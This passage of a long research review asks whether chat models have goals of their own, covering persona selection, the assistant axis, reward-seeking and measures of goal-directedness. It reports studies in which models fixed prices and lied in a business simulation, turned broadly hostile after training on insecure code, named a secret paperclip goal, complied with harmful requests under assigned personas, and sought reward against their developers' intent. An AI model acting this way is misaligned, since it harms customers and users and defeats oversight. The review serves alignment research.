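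Of the new articles, 31 per cent fitted the first kind of author, 33 per cent the second, and 36 per cent only the third. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author with 98 per cent accuracy from the network's activations at the fifth token. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first kind, 89 per cent of the statements it generated were ones that kind of author would believe.

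The network as a whole held neither set of beliefs, since its articles contradicted each other. It had learned to infer an author from the text so far and continue as that author would. Andreas claims that real language models sometimes infer an author's beliefs, desires and intentions in this way, and that these then influence what the model writes. One of his examples is a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked whether a review was positive. Fixing the neuron's value controlled the tone of new reviews. His examples are small, old networks, but they show how a network can produce text with a consistent point of view without having one itself.

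### Twenty questions

Suppose a user asks a chat model to think of an object, then tries to identify it with up to twenty yes-or-no questions. A human player would choose an object, such as a bicycle, and answer with it in mind. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chat model generates answers that fit its earlier ones without first choosing an object, so many objects remain possible until it names one. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the first version may name a bicycle and the second a wheelbarrow, with both fitting all the earlier answers.

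Shanahan and colleagues describe this result but don't measure how often it happens. A network could in principle settle on an object when it processes the request, because its later steps can use activations from earlier tokens. If it did, every regenerated reply should name the same object. Consistent answers alone don't show that the network settled on an object. The benchmark *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) includes a version of the game in which the model loses if it contradicts itself, but a model could win without ever choosing a word.

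In a single guessing game, the user can't tell whether the other player chose an object at the start or settled on one while answering. Suppose the possible objects are a dog, a cat, an oak and a rose. One player picks an object at random before the first question. Another picks nothing and answers "yes" to "Is it an animal?" half the time. The next question is "Does it bark?" after a "yes" or "Is it a tree?" after a "no", and this player again answers "yes" half the time. With either player, each object is the answer in a quarter of games. Game theorists call the first player's method a mixed strategy and the second's a behaviour strategy. A policy in Liu and colleagues' notation is a behaviour strategy, so their game can describe a chat model that never chose an object.

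The assistant may not be a player with a settled private state. In the Portland game, the user knows from the start which city she wants. But if a chat model haggles over a price and claims to have a minimum in mind, that minimum may not exist until someone asks for it, and a regenerated reply may give a different one.

Shanahan and colleagues point out that this is easy to fix by having the model write "bicycle" in a monologue that the user doesn't see. Reasoning models already write such text, but the application may not keep it. The gpt-oss format deletes hidden reasoning between turns, so the model wouldn't see "bicycle" on the next turn and could choose a wheelbarrow instead. If the application keeps the reasoning, or the model can save a note to a file, the choice can last for the whole game. The assistant then has a private state much like a human player's, but it's in the stored text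 rather than in the network's weights.

### A character that can buy a ticket

One reply is that a simulated agent with access to tools is an agent for practical purposes. If the assistant books a trip to the wrong Portland, the user loses money even if the assistant was only playing a travel agent. janus likewise asks, "aren't actions what ultimately matter?" Shanahan and colleagues maintain that the simulator has no goals, but they concede that the distinction between role-playing an agent and being one starts to look "a little moot" once the role-play has real effects.

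The reply is right about payoffs. In one simulation, a developer asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run a business and maximise profits, and the model fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. In a real market, customers would have paid the higher prices whether the goal belonged to the network or to a ruthless businessman it was portraying.

The distinction between the network and the character matters for predicting or changing the model's behaviour. A character's goal may disappear when the prompt describes a different character, whereas a goal of the network should remain.

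### The persona selection model

In February 2026, three researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, turned the simulator view into a more specific account of chat models. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, make four main claims:

1. During pre-training, a network learns to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems.
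2. Further training works like evidence about one persona, the Assistant. Each example makes characters who would have given that reply more probable.
3. The result is still a range of possible Assistants, and the conversation so far narrows it further.
4. The Assistant's traits largely determine how the deployed system behaves.

They do not claim that the basic idea is original. They also distinguish the Assistant, a character, from the AI assistant, the whole system that people use.

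The second claim is essentially Bayes' rule. Suppose a developer trains the network on an example in which the assistant slips a security flaw into a program without being asked. With some invented numbers, the probabilities change as follows:

| Possible Assistant | Probability before | Chance of adding the flaw | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and competent | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
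| Careless | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Malicious | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

The malicious character is twenty times as probable as before. This would explain the surprising finding by Betley and colleagues (2025) that networks trained to write insecure code also began to express a desire to harm people. If the user asks for insecure code in the training example, a helpful character would write it too, so the example is little evidence of malice. Researchers have found that rewording the request in this way prevents the wider bad behaviour.

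The persona selection model is a bit too flexible as an explanation. In the table, the most probable character after training is careless rather than malicious, so the model could also have explained the result if the networks had only become sloppier. Another result is stronger evidence for it. A network trained to use archaic names for birds went on to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by giving the number of US states as 38. It's difficult to see why this would happen unless the network had inferred something about who was writing.

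Marks and colleagues also point to behaviour that nobody seems to have trained. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about why "our ancestors" craved sugar, as if it were human. When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's hidden reasoning with a line about not revealing its secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories and essays about dangerous AI. They think it very unlikely that training rewarded an interest in paperclips, and suggest that the network chose a plausible secret for an AI character. So a goal that appears in a model's reasoning may belong to the character the network is writing.

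Evidence from inside the models mostly supports the view that training reuses existing characters. In GPT-4o, researchers found a feature (a recurring pattern in the activations) that became more active after training on bad examples. Adjusting it could increase or suppress the resulting misbehaviour. The feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Most features carry over from the base model to the chat model, and one study found that fewer than 1 per cent were new. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that base models encode emotion as well as chat models do. Marks and colleagues warn that reused features may be easier to interpret, which would bias this evidence in favour of their account.

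However, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that chat models can recognise text they generated, whereas base models can't. This suggests that further training adds the ability. The paper interprets it as recognition of the Assistant character, which would be the model's "self" if it has one.

### Could anything besides the character have goals?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant is the only source of goal-directed behaviour, and they describe a range of views. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. At the other, the network is an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own purposes and could stop playing it. AI researchers call this creature a shoggoth, after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories.

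The router view is an intermediate one, in which training adds a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. Suppose a network can write as Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics but to be well informed otherwise. The network could learn to write as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up, in which case the system would deceive the user even though neither character lies.

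A router could also produce the targeting of exploitable users that Williams and colleagues found, just by picking the character that each kind of user approves of. The system would then act as if it were seeking approval, even if no character had approval as a goal.

When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without any chat formatting, it continued as if the request were part of a code file. They count this against the shoggoth view, because a network with a strong goal of its own might be expected to pursue that goal outside the assistant's turn too.

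In another test, a user message offered one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip, and stopped just before the result. Heads meant a question about dice, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The network continued the user's message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The bias appeared across 50 variations, while the base model usually gave the two results about equal probability.

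The Assistant's preferences can also affect the user's lines. In the game tree, the network biases a chance event that neither player should control. This is hard to reconcile with a purely neutral simulator, but it doesn't show that there is a hidden player. Marks and colleagues note that the network may have preferences of its own, it may tend to write stories in which things turn out as the Assistant wants, or the Assistant's traits may carry over to the other characters.

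They expect that much more reinforcement learning could make their account less complete. Such training grew substantially during 2025, and their impression is that the account still predicted behaviour as well as before, but they offer no measurement.

### The assistant axis and persona drift

If the Assistant is one character among many, researchers should be able to locate it among the others in the network's activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, generated 1,200 answers per role, and averaged each role's activations over the answers where the model took on the role. The assistant axis is the average for the ordinary assistant minus the average for the roles. In all three models, it lies close to the direction in which the roles differ most. Consultants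 and reviewers are near the assistant's end, and bards and ghosts are near the other.

When Lu and colleagues pushed base models towards the assistant's end, the models described themselves more often as therapists, consultants and similar professionals. This fits the claim that the Assistant is built from characters the network had already learned.

They then tracked each model's position over 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation and another language model as the user. The models stayed near the assistant's end while they helped with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. An earlier study, which *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises, found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself.

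Lu and colleagues found that the model's position on the axis depends mostly on what the user has just written, whereas "drift" suggests a gradual slide. The latest user message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. In one conversation, the user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it gave unethical advice in character. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it had returned to the assistant's usual range, and it refused a request about fake passports in half of the reruns.

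This seems to conflict with Mehta and colleagues' chat logs, in which a chatbot's earlier delusional messages had the largest influence on its later ones. But position on the axis isn't the same as delusional content. The chatbot's past replies can also influence its next one through the user, whose latest message depends on the earlier conversation.

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues stopped the activations from moving too far from the assistant's end. At selected layers, they replaced the activations *h* with:

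h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

*v* is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the axis has length 1 and τ is 5, a position of 3 is raised to 5 and a position of 6 stays the same. When prompts assigned Qwen and Llama a harmful character, this limit reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent. Overall performance on tests of mathematics, knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence did not fall.

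This is good evidence that the character's position helps cause the behaviour, but it comes from medium-sized models without reasoning training, and the drift measurements used simulated users.

### Three candidates for the player's seat

The player could be the network, the character it writes, or the whole deployed system, which includes the standing instructions, sampling software, memory and tools. If the player has a goal, these options lead to different predictions about what happens when part of the set-up changes.

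| Candidate | The developer changes the prompt | The prompt assigns another persona | Another user arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Same goal, perhaps new tactics | Same goal behind a new character | Same goal, new tactics |
| Persona | Same goal if the character stays the same | The new character's goal | Same goal, unless the user's messages shift the character |
| Deployed system | Possibly a new goal, since the prompt is part of the player | A different player with the same tools | Same standing goal, but different stored information |

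Suppose an airline's assistant always recommends the airline's own flights. If the behavior stops when the airline deletes one line from the standing instructions, the preference belonged to the deployed system. If it stops only when the prompt assigns a different character, the preference belonged to the persona. If it continues under every prompt, and also affects the user's messages when the network writes them, the network is the best candidate.

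Changing the persona can change behaviour a great deal. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the models gave harmful replies to 0.5 to 4.5 per cent of harmful questions. The rate rose to 65 to 89 per cent when a prompt assigned them a character likely to comply. The network's weights were the same, so if it has a goal of avoiding harm, that goal doesn't persist well when the character changes.

The philosophical paper *Where is the Mind?* (2026) suggests that personas are stable regions in the space of possible characters. If so, the same persona can appear in many conversations, and a few odd messages needn't replace it. This would weaken the objection that a persona is too short-lived to be a player because every prompt can create a new one.

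The network also affects the characters it writes. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) describes 214 simulations of a social network whose members were all language models. Each member had a persona, a summary of its recent activity, and tools for reading and posting. Roytburg and Ippolito rotated five models through the personas and counted the comments each member's posts received.

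With two models, model choice explained 10.2 per cent of the variation in comments per post, and persona explained 8.6 per cent. With four models, model choice explained 31.7 per cent and persona 5.6 per cent. The same persona received 23 per cent fewer comments per post when Magistral-Small wrote its posts than when gpt-oss-20b did. If the persona were the whole player, changing the network should have made little difference.

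These personas were thin, though, with only a name, a short biography and up to five old posts. Comments also measure how others react to a member's style, which is weak evidence of what the member is trying to achieve. The persona, as well as the model, clearly affected a member's wording. A classifier identified the persona from the wording 33 per cent of the time, fourteen times the rate expected by chance. It identified the model 92 per cent of the time, but there were only five models to choose from.

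For writing down the game, the deployed system is probably the best choice of player. It makes the bookings, and it can keep a private choice from one turn to the next. Its policy is the network's probability for each token given everything in the input:

π₂(a | s) = p(a | c, s)

Here *s* is the visible conversation and *c* is the text that only the system has, such as standing instructions and saved notes. Adding an instruction or deleting a note changes *c*, and therefore the policy, but not the weights. Updating the network changes *p*, so the user may face a different player even if the assistant's name, instructions and saved notes stay the same.

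## Whether a chat model has an internal objective that it maximises

A deployed chat model makes the assistant's moves, but it may not make them to achieve anything. Liu and colleagues assume it has an "internal goal", but this is hard to test.

The question is difficult partly because people use "objective" for at least three things. The training reward is the score that the developer's algorithm increases, such as a reward model's rating. It is part of the training software, and a chat model in use normally runs without it. A fitted utility is a function that an observer chooses because it matches the model's behaviour. An internal objective is a goal that the model itself represents and selects its outputs to achieve.

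The reward used in training, the goal that predicts a model's behaviour, and any goal inside the network could all differ in a single booking assistant. Suppose the developer rewards bookings that users confirm within a minute. The goal "get the cheapest ticket" might predict nearly everything the assistant does, because people confirm cheap tickets quickly. The network might contain neither goal and have learned only to list fares from low to high.

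*Two notions of a goal* similarly distinguishes the success metric that drives learning from the target state that guides action. People never stop learning, so they learn and pursue target states at the same time. After a model's training ends, only the pursuit of target states can continue, so the training reward can affect the model's behaviour only through the weights it helped shape.

### Any behaviour maximises something

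An observer can fit a utility function to any system, as with the program that only writes "Tell me more." For a complete conversation *h*, let:

U(h) = 1 if every assistant message in *h* is one that the assistant would in fact write at that point, and 0 otherwise

The assistant trivially maximises an objective that gives a score of 1, the highest possible value, to whatever it writes. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) makes the same point about a creature that just twitches on the ground.

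The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this point to argue that consistent choices are not enough to make a system goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts the argument as technically sound but argues that Shah overlooks a real connection between consistent choices and goals.

A fitted utility becomes informative when it is simple and the observer fixes it before seeing the behaviour it is meant to predict. With the payoffs from the Portland example, booking the likelier city at once has an expected payoff of 20*p* − 10, where *p* is the probability of that city, while asking has a payoff of 9. An assistant with these payoffs should ask when *p* is below 0.95 and book without asking when *p* is above it.

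If an observer fits these payoffs to flight bookings and they also predict when the assistant asks about hotels, trains and restaurant tables, the description has passed a test it could have failed. The function that gives 1 to whatever the assistant did can't pass such a test, because it predicts nothing about hotels until someone has watched the assistant book them. Even if the description passes, the network might not represent any payoffs.

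### Utilities from forced choices

Instead of watching what a model does, an observer can ask what it prefers. In a forced-choice test, the model sees descriptions of two outcomes and has to pick one. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) fitted utilities to language models' choices of this kind. A common way to do the fitting is to give each outcome a utility and assume that:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(U_A − U_B))

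Suppose a model picks a refund over a voucher 80 per cent of the time, and a voucher over a seat upgrade 80 per cent of the time. Each gap in utility is then about 1.39, so the gap between the refund and the upgrade is 2.77, and the model should pick the refund over the upgrade 94 per cent of the time. If it does so only half the time, its choices don't come from a single utility scale.

Any behaviour maximises a function that always returns 1. Accounting for a model's choices between pairs of outcomes with one utility per outcome is a much stricter standard. A hundred outcomes form 4,950 pairs, and a hundred utilities have to account for the choices in all of them, so a good fit would be a real finding about the model's answers.

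The model's answers may also be unstable. Suppose it picks the refund 95 per cent of the time when the refund comes first in the question, but 45 per cent of the time when it comes second. The average is 70 per cent, which gives a utility gap of 0.85, but the model doesn't pick the refund 70 per cent of the time in either order. Rewording the outcomes can have the same effect. A forced choice can also create a preference where the model would have said it had none, if allowed. A fitted utility should at least survive a change of order, a change of wording and the addition of a "no preference" option before anyone treats it as a sign of an internal objective.

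Even a stable fit would describe only answers to a questionnaire, which may not match the model's behaviour. For example, a model that always picks the refund when asked might still offer customers vouchers. If the persona selection model is right, the answers may reflect the preferences of the Assistant character, which could change with the prompt.

### Does reward become the goal?

The training reward is an obvious guess at what a chat model's internal objective would be. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that this guess is usually wrong. The argument is about policy-gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms. In the simplest of them, each update has the form:

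change in weights = step size × return × gradient of log π(a | s)

The gradient is the direction in weight space that makes the chosen action more probable, and the return determines how far the weights move in that direction. If the assistant asked "Oregon or Maine?" and the conversation earned a return of 9, the update strengthens whatever computations produced the question. The network doesn't receive the 9 as an input, and the formula doesn't require it to represent reward.

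Turner imagines a developer who presses a button to reward an AI whenever it puts trash in a can. The computations active at that moment are mostly about trash, so the reward strengthens those. If the AI later learns that the button exists, its training has given it no particular reason to press it. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for a system that reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can have only one.

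One objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce systems that want high reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution likewise selected for passing on genes, but most people care about other things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin.

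Turner's argument shows that reward need not become the goal, but it is less convincing as a forecast about chat models. Turner noted at the time that pre-training a language model before reinforcement learning changes the starting point in ways the essay didn't analyse. Pre-training exposes a chat model to many descriptions of graders, tests and reward before it receives any reward. Its early reasoning can therefore include guesses about what the grader will reward, and when a guess leads to higher reward, the update strengthens that kind of reasoning too.

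### The case for reward-seeking

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compares several accounts of what training produces. Some people expect AI systems to pursue reward, others expect a bundle of habits for different situations, and others an almost arbitrary long-term goal. The post points out that all these accounts are justified in the same way, by arguing that such a system would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. High reward in training therefore can't show which account is correct.

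Some arguments suggest that training might lead a model to pursue reward as its goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that this goal is simple and requires less reasoning, since a system with a different ultimate goal would first have to work out that earning reward now would serve it. A comment on *Physics of RL* adds that training on varied tasks may favour patterns that work across all of them. For example, working out what the grader will reward could help with selling tickets, writing essays and coding, whereas listing fares from low to high helps only with selling tickets.

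The resulting goal could also be close to reward. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* includes the possibility that a model pursues strong reinforcement of each action rather than high reward over the episode.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI instilled contrasting beliefs in models to measure whether their behaviour follows what they believe earns reward. Apollo Research concludes that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking during training, and that the resulting models may act against their developers' intentions when they believe this will earn more reward. This counts against a strong reading of Turner, on which reward only builds habits. But a model could follow its beliefs about reward either because it values reward itself or because it expects reward to serve some other aim, and its behaviour could look the same in both cases.

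People disagree about how much of this applies to ordinary chat. A participant in the discussion *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that unconditional reward-seeking doesn't explain people's everyday experience of these models well, because such a model would be less trustworthy on average. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* cites a sample of ChatGPT traffic in which reviewers confirmed about 0.03 per cent of the assistant's turns as "metagaming", which roughly means that the model reasoned about how it was being assessed. The person who quotes this figure suspects it is too low. It also can't include cases where the grader influenced the model but the model didn't write that down.

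Redwood Research defines "motivation" broadly, as something that favours actions the system believes will lead to some result. It says the term describes only inputs and outputs, and even "an opening bracket should have a closing bracket" can count. A finding of reward-seeking in this sense is therefore closer to a well-tested fitted utility than to an internal objective.

Knowing what internal objective a chat model has, if any, can be very useful. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in use, depending on what motivated the behaviour. For example, Williams and colleagues' results don't show whether the models they trained on thumbs-up ratings were pursuing approval.

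### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) tries to replace the yes-or-no question with a measurement. It starts from Dennett's view that we may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict what it does. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much the goal improves the prediction.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese either to its left or to its right. The mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. To find out how goal-directed it is, an observer proposes a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The observer then models the mouse as choosing each move *d* with a probability proportional to:

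e^(β × expected utility of *d*)

The number β is the reliability with which the mouse pursues the utility. At 0 it moves at random, and at very high values it always picks the better move. The observer uses whichever β predicts the mouse best, and calculates:

MEG = average log-probability of the mouse's actual moves under this model − the same average if moves were random

The best β here is log 2, about 0.69, which gives the correct figure of 80 per cent. The first average is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, and the second is log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse therefore scores −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves. The score for a longer task is the sum of the scores for its individual decisions.

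Sensibly, the measure gives the same score when all the utilities are doubled, and it gives a system zero for any goal that its actions can't affect. More surprisingly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because consistent avoidance is just as unlikely to be an accident.

MacDermott and colleagues also tested systems that followed the best possible policy in a grid with a cliff along one edge. When they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, the score for reaching it fell. Reaching an easy target is weak evidence of a goal because many policies reach it by accident. This makes it hard to infer the goals of chat models, whose supposed goals are often broad. Many different replies would help someone who asks for birthday party ideas, so a helpful reply is weak evidence that the model was pursuing helpfulness.

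The result also depends heavily on which outcomes the observer looks at. If the candidate goals can refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that scoring a language model against the text it writes would not be very insightful. The observer should instead look at an effect of the text, such as which city appears on the ticket.

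The score applies only to the situations in which the observer measured it. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference takes them to different parts of the grid. A conversation can branch similarly after the first reply.

### Separating effort from ability

A system can also miss a target because it lacks the ability to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They calculate it as:

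(actual return − return from random choices) / (return from full use of ability − return from random choices)

In one test of goal-directedness, a model builds the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement has a typical error of 10 per cent of the height, so measuring several times helps. A tower of two randomly chosen blocks averages 15 centimetres. Suppose a model could reach 17.5 centimetres with careful measurement but reaches only 16.5. Its goal-directedness is its actual gain over the random average divided by the gain it could have made, or 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6.

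To estimate what careful measurement could achieve, Everitt and colleagues gave each model the separate task of finding only the height of one block. They recorded its errors, then simulated thousands of towers chosen with errors of that size. They used the same approach for harder tasks, such as arranging blocks into two towers of similar height while some of the model's actions went wrong at random.

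Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks, especially when they had to gather information. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then took one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability. In a test with Gemini 2.0 Flash, an instruction to "really go for it" raised performance, but not to the level the model was capable of.

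Everitt and colleagues also tested persistence. They asked each model to build a tower of 15 blocks. The tower collapsed once it reached a certain height, and the model could then start again or give up. Except for the Gemini models, models that scored higher on the other tasks also rebuilt more. The models also ranked in roughly the same order across the main tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something fairly general.

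These models date from early 2025 or before, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because those models often invented the environment's responses. Current systems may do much better. The more important limit is that every goal came from the prompt, so the score measures how fully a model pursues a goal it was given, not whether it has one of its own. A low score could even be a sign of some other goal. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained the models to keep their outputs short, which would discourage a tenth measurement.

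### Looking for the goal inside

An internal objective should leave some trace in the network's activations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined behavioural tests with probes for such traces. In the tests, gpt-oss-20b had to move one step at a time through a square grid to a goal square. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open rooms to mazes. The model received the whole grid as text.

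The model made fewer optimal moves as the grids got larger and more maze-like. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference. We'd expect this if the model responded to the task rather than to incidental features, such as whether the goal was on the left.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves went towards the key. They suspect that it had learned from games that keys are worth having, which would mean that a habit from training can compete with the goal in the prompt.

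Arghal and colleagues then trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations before it began to reason. The probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It was poor at identifying walls but placed the goal, on average, less than two squares from its true position, even on the largest grids. They trained a second probe to predict the model's coming moves. After the model had reasoned, this probe predicted the next move correctly 66 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for random guessing. Before the model had reasoned, it predicted the next five moves correctly 7 per cent of the time, against 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Assuming that the model would keep going in a straight line would probably also beat random guessing.

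On average, 58 per cent of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues suggest that many failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but with only four possible moves, an inaccurate reconstruction would make some wrong moves look right by chance. Over all moves, the real grid also matched the model's behaviour better than the reconstruction did (87 against 82.5 per cent).

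The prompt also supplied the goal square's position, and a network could represent where the goal is without being disposed to go there, just as it can represent the walls. To show that the representation guides the choice, researchers would have to change it and see the moves change. Arghal and colleagues tried this by replacing activations with those from a grid in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activations at every layer at once, and only at the grid tokens or the token just before the move. Replacing everything the network had computed about the grid is fairly close to giving it a different grid. They describe the causal link as an open challenge.

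### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that none of these methods can measure goal-directedness objectively. One reason is that goals have no natural level of detail. The mouse may want cheese, this piece of cheese, something yellow, or an end to its hunger, and all four goals predict the same path across the grid. Likewise, a booking assistant might aim to book the right ticket, satisfy the customer or finish the conversation.

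Inspecting a model's internals may not reveal whether it has an objective. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that different systems, or different parts of one system, can implement the same goal in different ways, and that a goal may depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse that searches for something yellow may be heading for cheese without representing cheese. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Classifiers trained to identify the task from a network's weights did no better than chance.

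That experiment is weak evidence about chat models because it used raw weights. Weights are hard to compare across networks, since two networks can do the same thing with their internal units in a different order. This difficulty doesn't arise within a single network, and Arghal and colleagues recovered a good deal of information by reading activations in one.

Rajcic and Søgaard point out that MEG treats everything around the system as a fixed environment, which is more relevant to the two-player description. If two mice compete for the cheese, a step away from it may be a mistake or a bluff, and an observer can't tell which without knowing how each mouse expects the other to respond. Calculating this takes exponentially more work as the number of possible decisions grows. Fixing the user's policy makes the calculation manageable, as it does in training, but excludes the strategic behaviour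 that would make a chat model a player in the fullest sense.

The best answer to the general objection is that a measurement can depend on a choice of framework and still be informative. A car's speed depends on what we measure it against, but everyone who measures it against the road gets the same number. Similarly, an observer can specify two candidate goals and create a situation in which they would lead to different actions. If there is cheese on one side of the mouse and a yellow sponge on the other, the mouse's choice is evidence for or against each candidate, whoever is watching. The observer only has to list the goals whose difference matters, not every possible goal.

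Rajcic and Søgaard are open to an answer like this, and accept that the measures may be useful tools if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings. Accepting this answer means giving up the idea of a single correct description. Liu and colleagues write as if each player had one definite internal goal, but there may be no fact about which of several equally predictive goals a player has.

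### What a test in conversation would need

Most of the evidence above comes from grids, blocks and questionnaires rather than conversations with people. Everitt and colleagues cite Hong and colleagues (2023), who found that language models in dialogue didn't aim at any goal of their own or optimise for outcomes after several turns, but they studied much older models.

Laban and colleagues gave GPT-4o tasks either all at once or in pieces over several messages. It scored 90.9 with the whole task at once and 59.1 with the task in pieces. If we treat 90.9 as full use of the model's ability and zero as the random baseline, its goal-directedness with the task in pieces is 0.65. However, a task given all at once doesn't require the model to combine facts from several messages, so the gap may reflect a missing ability as much as a goal that the model failed to pursue.

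A better test would start with a specific candidate goal, such as getting users the ticket they want, and a rival explanation, such as a habit of asking "Oregon or Maine?" whenever the latest message contains "Portland". The standing instructions should leave the goal out, since otherwise the test would mainly measure whether the model follows instructions.

The test should then check whether one goal explains the model's choices over many turns, including choices about dates, airports and connections, and whether the model still pursues that goal after an interruption. Suppose the assistant asks which Portland the user means, and the user ignores the question, talks about her dog for three turns and then writes "OK, book it." An assistant with the goal of getting the right ticket should ask again, while one with only a habit triggered by the word "Portland" would not. But the model might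 ask again only because the question is still unanswered in the transcript. To control for this, researchers could have the user mention in passing that she is visiting her sister in Maine. The question is then still unanswered but no longer matters, so an assistant with the goal would book the ticket to Portland, Maine, without asking.

The same goal should require different means with different users. If a user answers questions, the assistant can ask. If a user ignores questions but reads confirmations carefully, it can book a refundable ticket and name the state in the first line of the confirmation. If a user does neither, it might look for the address of the user's hotel. An assistant that finds the right means for each of these users, including those with combinations of traits that are unlikely to have come up in training, is harder to explain as a collection of habits.

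A test of whether an assistant's goal is to book the right ticket or to win approval should include some users who are delighted with a wrong booking. An assistant seeking approval could leave the mistake alone, whereas one trying to book the right ticket would point it out.

Researchers also need to correct for the model's ability to notice what is missing. In a separate chat, they can show it the interrupted conversation and ask what information is still needed before booking. If the model identifies the missing city 90 per cent of the time but raises it unprompted only 45 per cent of the time, its score is 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5, on a scale where an assistant that never returns to the question scores 0.

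Good results on all these tests would support the claim that a fitted utility holds up in new conversations. To show that the model has an internal objective, researchers would also have to find a representation of the goal in the network and alter it. If the goal is shared, changing it from, say, the right ticket to the cheapest one should alter the model's question to the first user, its confirmation to the second and its search on behalf of the third. If only one of these changes, the representation probably controls just that behaviour and is not a shared goal.
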